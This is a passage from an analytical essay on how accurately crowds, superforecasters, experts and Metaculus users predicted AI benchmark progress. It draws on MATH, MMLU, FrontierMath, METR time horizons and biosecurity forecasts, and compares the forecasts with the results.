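The improvement that the forecasters had missed was real. The team also looked for signs that the models had memorised the answers. They changed the wording or the numbers in twenty problems that the 62-billion-parameter version had solved, and found that it did not do clearly better on the originals. In a sample of that version's correct answers, they estimated that about 8% rested on faulty reasoning.

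### A result on the last day

Google announced Minerva on June 30, 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. The published record was still 6.9% on June 29. If the question had resolved that day, the crowd's forecast would have been 5.8 points too high instead of too low, and Lifland and Steinhardt, who had expected less than the crowd, would have looked like better forecasters than the crowd instead of worse ones.

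This makes +37.6 a poor measure of how badly the crowd misunderstood AI. A record stays flat until someone publishes a better score, and then it jumps. When a large jump is likely but its date is uncertain, even a good median forecast will often be far from the result.

The better test is how much probability the forecasters gave to an early jump. Suppose a forecaster had given an 80% chance to slow progress, ending at around 12%, and a 20% chance to a breakthrough, ending at around 50%. Their median would have been about 13%, almost the same as the crowd's, but Minerva's score would have fallen at about their 90th percentile, which is not unusual. The crowd, according to *Language models surprised us*, treated any score above 20% as extremely unlikely. This was partly because of Hypermind's tool. Lifland said he would probably have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined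 several curves, but he doubted that his 95th percentile would have reached Minerva's 50.3% even then.

The record of 6.9% was also out of date. For comparison with Minerva, Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available language model, which scored 19.1%. Anyone with access could have run that test before June 30 and published the result. The crowd's forecast would then have been 6.4 points too low even without Minerva. The forecast looks too high on June 29 only because nobody had published a score for a model that people were already using.

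A quick jump also had some precedent. A commenter under Steinhardt's 2022 review pointed to LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, where the record rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper, similar to the rise on MATH. The commenter acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, and one well-chosen example proves little. But in July 2022 Steinhardt's group looked at a chart of progress on many benchmarks and saw that very large early gains were common, followed by slower progress. A forecaster who had started from that pattern in 2021 would at least have given a high score more probability.

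### The rest of the 2021 path

The contest also asked for forecasts for later years, which depend much less on the date of a single announcement. The table uses the lowest possible value of the record on each date, since a record can't fall.

| Date | Crowd's 2021 forecast for MATH | Record | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | about +49 |
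| June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% | at least +39 |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | at least +43 |

The last row uses o1's score from September 2024 on the 500-problem version of the test. Barnett's Metaculus question resolved at that score at the start of 2025.

If Google had published its paper a week later, the sign in the first row would have changed, but the other three rows would have stayed the same. The crowd was therefore wrong about more than the timing of one paper. It expected the record to pass 50% in 2025, but the record did so in less than a year.

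The four rows should not be counted as separate failures, though, because once Minerva had scored 50.3%, the forecasts for 2023 and 2024 were certain to be too low. A further gain of less than two points was enough to make the forecast in the last row too low as well. The record did keep rising quickly after Minerva, to well above the crowd's forecasts.

### The second round, June 2023

After the first results, Steinhardt made his own forecasts of the June 2023 results on MATH and MMLU. He and his research group spent an hour on them, and he published them in July 2022. Metaculus users were answering the same two questions, and Hypermind's forecasters could revise their earlier answers until August 14. The June 2023 results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU.

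| Forecaster | MATH forecast | Signed error | MMLU forecast | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | −3.4 | 82% | +4.4 |
| Metaculus users | 74% | −4.4 | similar to Steinhardt's | not available |
| Hypermind crowd | 64.1% | +5.5 | 72.5% | +13.9 |

Steinhardt was slightly too optimistic on MATH, where the result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and slightly too pessimistic on MMLU, where it fell at the 66th. Metaculus users expected a little more progress than he did. He judged that they had done slightly better overall, since his larger error was on MMLU.

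The good results of Steinhardt and Metaculus were not independent, because Steinhardt raised his median for MATH from 71% to 73% after seeing that Metaculus stood at 74%. Everyone also had a much better starting point than in 2021. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) opened on July 4, four days after Google announced Minerva, so its users began from a record of 50.3%. Both of the 2023 benchmark results relied on GPT-4, which makes them closer to one test of the forecasters than two.

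The median of 86.6% shown for Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* appears to be the closing forecast, as with Barnett's question, so the July 2022 forecast is the one to use.

Hypermind's forecast for MATH was respectable. It was further from the result than Steinhardt's, but its curve was narrower and still included the result. Steinhardt thought Hypermind's forecast deserved the better score. On MMLU, the result was far outside the crowd's range for the second year running.

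This time, the crowd could have made a better forecast from public information. Steinhardt had already pointed out that its forecast of 72.5% for a year later looked too low, using scores that were public in July 2022. Chinchilla held the MMLU record at 67.5%, but it got only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Minerva got 75.0%. Those subjects make up 19 of the 57 in the test. A model that matched the better of the two on every part would gain 20.1 × 19/57, or 6.7 points, over Chinchilla's score, for a total of 74.2%, which is already above the crowd's forecast.

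The recent trend pointed the same way. Steinhardt estimated that the MMLU record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, a pace that would have taken it to about 82% by June 2023. The crowd's forecast implied a rise of about 0.4 points a month. Other forecasters largely avoided this error with the same public information, so a common shock can't explain it.

The Hypermind crowd's forecasts were 8.9 points lower than Steinhardt's on MATH and 9.5 points lower on MMLU, though in 2021 the crowd had been the more optimistic of the two. Steinhardt had deliberately raised his forecasts after the first results to correct for his past underestimates, and the crowd apparently hadn't adjusted as much. One participant wondered whether some Hypermind forecasts were left over from the year before. Old forecasts can't fully explain the gap, because the crowd's MATH forecast for June 2023 had risen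 from 21% to 64.1%, but they might have held the MMLU figure down.

The same participant had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Another commenter argued that forecasting contests should welcome people with inside knowledge because they make the forecasts more accurate. The participant replied that anyone who had promised to keep the information secret was obliged not to use it. If others in that position also stay out, contests will lack forecasts from some of the best-informed experts.

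### Whether calculators count

In August 2023, GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH with the help of a tool that runs computer code. The decision not to count this score led to a dispute about the benchmark's rules. The person who defended the decision had helped collect the human scores, and pointed out that the human test-takers had worked without calculators and that many of the original competitions ban them. The same person was happy to allow calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams behind it permit them.

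Others objected that a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a neural network could in theory contain its own calculator. More practically, forecasters might not have known about the ban. It dated from early 2022, but it appeared in a comment under Barnett's question, and the new question's rules didn't mention it. Those rules allowed models to use scratch space and any training that avoided the test set, and left unclear cases to Steinhardt. Even he seems to have thought calculators were allowed. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, he listed them among the possible sources of progress on MATH and gave about a 50% chance that someone would try one, if at least one industry lab published a paper focused on mathematics.

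The score of 84.3% came too late to affect the June 2023 question under either reading. If it had come two months earlier and counted, it would have been at about the 80th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, still an ordinary result. The Hypermind crowd's error on MATH would have grown from 5.5 points to 20.2.

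## Panels that put the same questions to superforecasters and experts

The forecasters who underestimated progress on MATH in 2021 and 2022 didn't all answer the same question or use the same tool, which could explain some of the differences between them. A panel avoids this by giving separately recruited groups identical questions in the same months. Every group then faces the same surprises, which cancel out in comparisons of the groups' errors.

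A drawback of these panels is that organisers usually give everyone the same background notes, with past scores and earlier forecasts, and people who read the same notes tend to arrive at similar numbers. Agreement between groups is therefore weaker evidence that they already shared a belief. Disagreement is more informative, because the notes should have reduced it.

### The 2022 tournament

Most of the panel evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist, Philip Tetlock, also helped lead the Good Judgment Project. From June to October 2022, the Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. At least one published summary swaps the two numbers. Participants recorded initial forecasts, then discussed them in teams and revised them over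 several stages. They could earn money for accuracy and for persuasive written arguments.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. That is disappointing for a persuasion tournament but useful here, because the final forecasts still show what each group thought.

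The two samples were less distinct than the study's design required. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the expert sample probably included a fair number of rationalist-linked people. One participant later wrote that the organisers had apparently misclassified them as a superforecaster. Other participants complained about careless answers, such as giving an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050. The organisers also asked people to concentrate on their assigned questions, at least 15 each, so some benchmark forecasts may have received little thought. Careless answers matter less for group medians, because a few extreme answers can't move a median far.

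The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were very low. A typical first-stage forecast dates from July 2022, shortly after Google's Minerva had raised the record to 50.3%. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%. Taken at face value, they saw only a one in twenty chance that the record would rise by more than 4.7 points in about two years, but it did so within one year.

The most likely explanation is that many of them hadn't heard about Minerva. Steinhardt, who compared the two stages in his 2023 review, thought some may have run out of time, but he also thought the forecasts suggested poor intuitions about the pace of progress. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, but Steinhardt pointed out that they may simply have heard the news before their forecasts were due. If so, the first stage mostly measured whether forecasters followed AI announcements.

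By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their MATH forecasts considerably but hadn't changed their minds much about AI risk. This suggests that new results influenced them more than the experts' arguments did.

### How the benchmark forecasts turned out

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 forecasts, out of 172, whose outcomes were known. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks. These are presumably probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one, so subtracting each from 100 gives the percentile of the actual score in that group's forecast.

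| Benchmark | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' outcome percentile | Experts' outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 90.7 | 78.6 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 92.8 | 75.0 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 79.9 | 56.5 |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress on all three tests, the superforecasters by more. The experts' forecast for QuALITY was only slightly too low, and their errors on MATH and MMLU were unremarkable. The superforecasters gave the actual MATH and MMLU results less than a 10% chance. On every test, the experts gave the actual result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did.

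Fisher's method, a standard technique, combines each group's three results into one test of how surprising they are. If the results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters about 4% of the time and as badly as the experts about 28% of the time. But they were not independent, and if one cause drove all three, the superforecasters' record would be little more surprising than a single result near their 90th percentile. This is moderate evidence that the superforecasters were biased and very little evidence that the experts were.

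The experts did better because their medians were higher, not because they were more cautious. Steinhardt noticed in 2023 that the distance from the median to the 95th percentile was smaller for the experts than for the superforecasters. He had made his own forecast of the 2024 MATH record at about the same time. His median was almost the same as the experts' (80.7%, against their 80%), but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. He attributed the difference to practice in calibration.

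Accounts differ on when these questions resolved. When it announced the scoring, the Institute said the 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025, but that is the cut-off for the whole set. Steinhardt reviewed the benchmark questions in 2023 and found that they covered 2024 and 2030, so the resolved forecasts must be those for 2024.

The probabilities fit the middle of that year better than the end. If the experts' combined forecast for MATH was roughly a bell curve with a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%, they would have given a 21.4% chance to a score of about 87% or higher. OpenAI's o1 reached 94.8% in September 2024, and the experts would have given a score that high only about a 5% chance. The calculation is rough, partly because a few very optimistic experts could raise a group's average probability without changing its median.

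On this estimate, the experts' signed error on MATH was about +7 points. In 2021 the Hypermind crowd had forecast 31% for June 2024, which would be about 56 points too low. The tournament's experts forecast a year later, when they could see that the record had passed 50%, so their smaller error doesn't necessarily mean they were better forecasters than the crowd.

The tournament also asked how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than five months after the tournament ended, probably cost around $60 million, though the estimates are uncertain. The superforecasters were again too low, while the experts were closer. Both groups also expected AI to win Olympiad gold much later than it did. Including that question lowers the average probability given to the four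 AI results to 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts.

### Where the same groups expected too much

The AI questions were only part of the set. On two green technologies, both groups expected far more progress than there was.

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
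| Carbon dioxide that machines remove from the air, per year | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The carbon capture forecasts were too high by factors of 32 and 60, so a general reluctance to expect technological progress doesn't explain why these groups were too cautious about benchmarks.

The experts were the more optimistic group on both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Their lead on AI is therefore weaker evidence of superior knowledge than it first appears. Specialists may simply expect more from their technology than outsiders do, and AI may be a field where the higher expectations happened to be right. Two climate questions are too few to confirm this explanation, and the AI and climate specialists were presumably mostly different people.

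Superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate over all the resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the differences weren't statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, which scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

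Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the participants' median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but no such evidence for the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so the overall result doesn't show that a simple rule would have predicted the benchmarks. A no-change rule in October 2022 would have kept the MATH record at 50.3%, but by the following June it was 69.6%. Extending a trend would have worked better on MMLU, but not perfectly. Steinhardt's estimate of 1.2 points a month gives about 96% for June 2024, compared with the 90.0% that Google had reported six months earlier.

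One hope behind the tournament was that short-run accuracy would show whose views on long-run risk deserve more trust. The experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. In the Institute's data, correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on various long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The data therefore don't support the claim that the superforecasters' errors on benchmarks discredit their lower estimate of extinction risk.

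That result doesn't rule out a link within AI, since the accuracy scores also cover forecasts about hydrogen, nuclear weapons and many other topics. A small number of related AI questions is unlikely to reveal one. A better test will come in 2030, when the question of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists resolves. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

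### Virology on paper and at the bench

Superforecasters and specialists have also underestimated how quickly AI would progress on a test unrelated to mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, examined whether language models could make epidemics more likely. Its participants were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in geopolitical forecasting. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

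Panelists estimated the risk that a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how each of thirteen possible AI capabilities would change that risk. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting experiments.

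Participants also forecast when AI would reach these capabilities, and most expected the virology result after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top team by April 2025, so a typical forecast was at least five years too late. AI had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

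These errors may reflect the participants' limited knowledge of existing models more than their expectations of progress. AI reached the virology result within months of the survey, so the best models must already have been fairly close. Someone can have a doctorate in biology or a good record on geopolitical questions without knowing how well the latest model does on a specialised test. Both groups could have lacked the same information without sharing a theory about AI. The participants were not machine-learning experts, so their errors are not evidence of what people in that field believed.

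There is also a selection problem, because forecasts that were too slow can be seen to be wrong within months, while those that were too fast remain open for years. The study had thirteen scenarios, and an early result on one or two of them isn't enough to judge the forecasts for the rest.

A later study from the Institute with much the same design found an error in the opposite direction. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a randomised trial. In the trial, the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices laboratory materials and eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the others could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed.

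| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share completing all three tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians lay between those of the other two groups. Every group expected language models to help, but the trial found no significant benefit. The percentages correspond to only about five successes without the models and four with them. Still, if the typical forecast of 27% had been right, there would have been about 21 successes with the models, and chance can't plausibly explain that gap.

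Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test but overestimated how useful it would be as a laboratory assistant. A general tendency to underrate AI does not easily explain both errors. They may have made both because they assumed that test scores and practical usefulness would rise together. The superforecasters again gave the lowest forecasts, but theirs were the most accurate for the trial, reversing the order of accuracy from the 2022 benchmarks.

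### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Institute began a much larger panel in June 2025. It surveys members about once a month and plans to continue for at least three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) count 339 experts in the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters from Good Judgment's official list.

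Experts receive up to $2,000 a year and superforecasters up to $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy. Superforecasters nevertheless spend a median of 90 minutes on each survey, compared with 44 minutes for experts.

People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded, on a broad definition that includes anyone working on AI safety. The share from top AI laboratories fell from 18% of invitees to 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences and found no meaningful change in the results, so the overlap between experts and effective altruism doesn't seem to drive this panel's forecasts.

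The four kinds of expert also gave similar forecasts, with small and rarely significant differences. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because every member sees the same historical figures and background notes with each question, and an economist with no special knowledge of language models may rely heavily on this material. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts too, but expected slightly less progress overall.

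#### FrontierMath

In its first survey, in summer 2025, the panel forecast the best score on FrontierMath, whose problems can take a mathematics doctoral student several days. The median expert expected 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Among the experts, 23% gave a median forecast of at least 90%.

The record was 40.7% by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares the panel's forecasts with later results. Benjamin Todd is a panel member and a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism. His forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, which he describes as higher than most, so the record had passed most members' forecasts for that date before 2026 began.

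If 94% counts under the panel's rules, the forecasts for 2030 are already too low by at least 19 points for experts and 44 points for the public. The later scores may not be strictly comparable, because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a revised set of problems. The revision is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the public's, but it could change the exact error.

#### LiveCodeBench Pro

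The panel's forecasts for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, became outdated even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the fourth survey, from November and December 2025. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, the Institute recorded a score of 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, so the 2026 forecast will be at least 19 points too low.

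The percentages make the jump look more precise than it was. A reader pointed out under the Institute's post that the hard section had only 15 problems at the time, so each was worth 6.7 points. The experts were in effect predicting two correct answers in 2026 and five in 2030, and GPT-5.2 got five. The best earlier models had solved only one problem each, but together they had solved three. By that count, AI as a whole went from three problems to five, a smaller advance than the rise from 7% to 33% suggests.

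Todd puts the record at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight of 15 problems if he is using the same set. Even the Institute's lower figure shows that the forecast for 2026 was too low. For 2030, it shows only that the record has already reached the experts' median.

Forecasters disagreed more than the medians suggest. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, so some of the supposedly more cautious group had allowed for rapid progress.

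#### METR's time horizon

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take human experts. An 80% time horizon of three hours means that the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert about three hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports its panel's forecasts, made in April and May 2026, of the longest 80% horizon by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

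On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd writes that most people expected three hours and that AI had reached this in April. Apart from the small difference in dates, this is right for the public, but the experts' median was 3 hours 24 minutes and the superforecasters' was 3 hours 30 minutes, both slightly above the Mythos result. With more than seven months left, both forecasts were likely to prove too low, but neither had yet been shown to be wrong.

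The panel also predicted when the time horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters therefore expected faster progress than experts on both time-horizon questions, the reverse of 2022. Todd's general claim that superforecasters underestimated recent progress the most doesn't hold for this benchmark.

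The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by December means doubling about every seven months, but going from there to eight hours some time in 2030 means doubling only about every two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' answers imply a much gentler change, to a doubling time of 10 to 20 months after 2026. Medians from separate questions needn't be perfectly consistent, since different people may be in the middle each time, but it's hard to see why experts as a group would expect such a sharp slowdown just after the end of the year.

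#### Resolved forecasts and early misses

The forecasts in the table are at different stages, and only the last has reached its date.

| Forecast | Group medians | Latest figure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% | Overtaken early, if the revised test counts |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% | Certain to be too low |
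| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard) by end of 2030 | Experts 33% | At least 33% | Reached early |
| METR 80% horizon by end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours in May | Public's forecast overtaken, others open |
| Share of US work hours using generative AI, end of 2025 | About 4% for most forecasters | 5.7% | Date has passed, forecast too low |

Early misses give a biased picture of the panel's accuracy. A forecast for a record score can prove too low at any time, but it can't prove too high until its date arrives. A check in 2026 of which forecasts for 2030 have already failed will therefore find only underestimates, even if half of the panel's forecasts eventually turn out too high. By May 2026 the panel had answered roughly forty to fifty questions, and Todd's comparison covers the ones on which something has happened. The early failures are still errors, and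 some are very large, but counting them can't show how often the panel errs in each direction.

The one forecast that has reached its date is weak evidence that the panel shared a belief in slow progress. Panel members saw a baseline for AI use of 2% of work hours, taken from an early version of a study. According to Murphy and colleagues, a later version gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. A member who expected AI use to double by the end of 2025 would have answered 4%. If the figures are comparable, use grew by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. The panel would then have underestimated the level of AI use but overestimated its growth, because everyone started from the same outdated number.

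Forecasts of AI revenue have also proved low. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the figure had passed $100 billion by July. Unlike a benchmark record, revenue can fall before the forecast date, though a fall back to $90 billion would be surprising.

Superforecasters were also slow to expect AI to rival them at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes the panel's finding that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a continuing test of forecasting skill, by 2028, which was earlier than the other groups expected. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that an AI system ranked above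 them on questions drawn from prediction platforms. AI had already matched them in May on questions drawn from data such as financial series. Likely parity falls slightly short of the clear win in the forecast, but it came well before 2028.

Both groups have since raised their expectations. In the first and eighth surveys, they rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale up to 10, with credit cards at 7 and electricity at 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by about half in nine months. If they continue to learn from the same results and move closer together, their future errors will probably be more strongly correlated than their errors in 2022.

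## Open platforms and self-selected surveys

The panels put a few dozen questions to groups that the organisers had chosen. Open platforms such as Metaculus have resolved many more questions about AI, which makes a consistent bias easier to test for. But anyone can join, and users pick the questions they answer, so nobody can sort the crowd into superforecasters, rationalist-linked forecasters and machine-learning experts. Metaculus regulars are probably closest to the rationalist-linked group, so their record is useful for judging that group but can't show whether the other two made the same errors.

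### The percentile test

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts on 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, which collected them through a tournament with prize money. Sixty-nine had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) used those 69 questions to check whether the forecasts were consistently too high or too low.

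The analysis used each question's closing "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to users with better records. The questions concerned outcomes at least six months away, so forecasters couldn't already know the answers, whereas they apparently knew the answer to Barnett's question about MATH by the time it closed.

The test starts by finding each result's percentile in the forecast distribution. On some questions, such as those about perplexity (a measure of how badly a language model predicts text), a lower number means faster progress. Prieto reversed these questions so that a high percentile always meant that forecasters had underestimated progress.

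If the forecasts are calibrated, about a tenth of the results should fall below the forecasts' 10th percentile, half below the 50th, and so on. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the actual and expected shares. If only 30% of results fall below the 50th percentile, the gap there is 20 points. With calibrated forecasts on 69 independent questions, the largest gap would exceed about 16 points only 5% of the time.

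When Prieto pooled all the questions, the test found no evidence of bias. This is only weak evidence that the forecasts were unbiased, because a crowd that was too low on 60% of the questions would often pass. The test can also miss two large biases that cancel out. For example, the results of 20 benchmark questions might be spread evenly over the top half of the forecasts, and the results of 20 questions about computing power evenly over the bottom half. The pooled percentiles would then be even, although forecasters were too low on every benchmark question and too high on every computing question.

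Something like this seems to have happened. The tournament had four kinds of question, and the errors differed between them.

| Kind of question | Example | Forecasters' error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a machine-learning test | Expected too little |
| Computing power | Total power of the 500 leading supercomputers | Expected too much |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield | Expected too much |
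| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Expected slightly too much, but consistent with no bias |

The difference between benchmarks and the computing and publication questions is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the average percentile on benchmarks didn't overlap with the interval for either of the other two. It overlapped with the interval for economic indicators by only two points.

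A forecaster could be far too optimistic about supercomputers or the number of papers without being too optimistic about AI. These errors therefore don't necessarily show that forecasters expected too much from the inputs to AI research and too little from the results. Prieto points out that the leading supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest don't have graphics chips, the usual hardware for AI. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing.

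The pooled results are therefore evenly spread partly because of the mix of questions the organisers happened to ask. If the organisers had asked more questions about benchmarks and fewer about supercomputers, the same forecasters might well have failed the test by underestimating progress.

The benchmark errors don't seem to have been due to unlucky timing, either. Minerva's MATH score came out on the last possible day, but Prieto found nothing similar among the tournament's biggest surprises, which included text and image benchmarks and had no obvious common cause. Still, most of the 69 questions resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the results come from one short period in AI research.

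Forecasters were also overconfident. When a result fell below their median forecast, it was more likely to be below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th. If they were well calibrated, four times as many results would fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

The tournament forecasts were poor overall. On the scoring rule Metaculus used, a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over the whole range gets zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved questions of this type on the site, and about 30% of the tournament forecasts scored below zero. Questions with more forecasters didn't get better forecasts, though even the smallest crowds had about 25 people.

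A more select group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier set of questions from late 2019 and early 2020. Prieto found no evidence of bias in the 34 questions that had resolved, but there were too few to look at benchmarks separately. The group scored 1.77 on the questions with a numerical answer, much better than the later crowd. This could be because they were better forecasters or because their questions were easier.

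### Evidence that forecasters expected too much

The earlier *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021) found weak evidence in the opposite direction. Dillon gathered all 259 AI questions on Metaculus, of which 64 had usable results by July 2021. Dillon used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, to avoid forecasts made when the answer was nearly known.

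The strongest evidence came from 41 yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether something would happen by a certain date. The forecasts implied that about 17.5 would resolve yes, but only 11 did. If the questions were independent and the forecasts calibrated, the chance of 11 or fewer resolving yes would be 2.5%.

Dillon warned that the true chance is higher, because faster or slower progress in AI would affect many questions at once. With an average correlation of just 0.05 between outcomes, the 41 questions would count as about 14 independent ones, and the chance of 11 or fewer would rise to roughly 12%. The result also depends on whose forecasts are used, since 11 would have been unsurprising given the forecasts at the crowd's 25th percentile, which were lower than most people's.

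Some of the developments failed to happen for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. In one case nobody seemed to have tried to improve the record. In another, a system met the technical requirements, but its makers hadn't met the question's requirement to submit the work to a journal. Forecasters who got these questions wrong had misjudged researchers' interests or the questions' detailed requirements more than the pace of AI.

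Sixteen other questions had numerical answers. Progress was faster than the crowd forecast on eight and slower on eight. The crowd was badly overconfident, since only two results fell inside its 50% intervals, which should have contained about half. If the intervals were well calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer would be about 1 in 480.

The remaining seven questions were about when something would happen, and six of the events came earlier than predicted. This isn't strong evidence that forecasters underestimated progress, because it leaves out the date questions that hadn't resolved. Of all 41 date questions, five were about events that the crowd had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then. Only two of those five events had happened, although a third arguably should have counted.

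Metaculus published its own review of 152 questions in 2023, partly in reply to an analysis that had called the site's performance on AI "near chance". On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd had a Brier score of 0.207, where lower is better and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. On the 88 questions with numerical answers, the crowd scored 0.096 on a similar measure, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly.

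The crowd therefore knew something about AI, but these scores can't show the direction of its errors. If five out of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each a 60% chance gets a Brier score of 0.26, and so does one who gave each 40%, although the first overestimated how many would happen and the second underestimated it. The review left the question of direction to Dillon.

It also averaged each forecast over the whole life of the question, including the last weeks, when the answer is often fairly clear. This is a reasonable way to judge a website, but it tends to overstate forecasters' foresight. The three studies are also not independent, because they use some of the same questions.

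### A million forecasts

A much larger study offers some evidence of the opposite error. *The knowability of the future*, by a team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University, examined about a million resolved questions from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold). The questions covered twelve subject areas, with horizons from hours to years. PNAS has since published the study.

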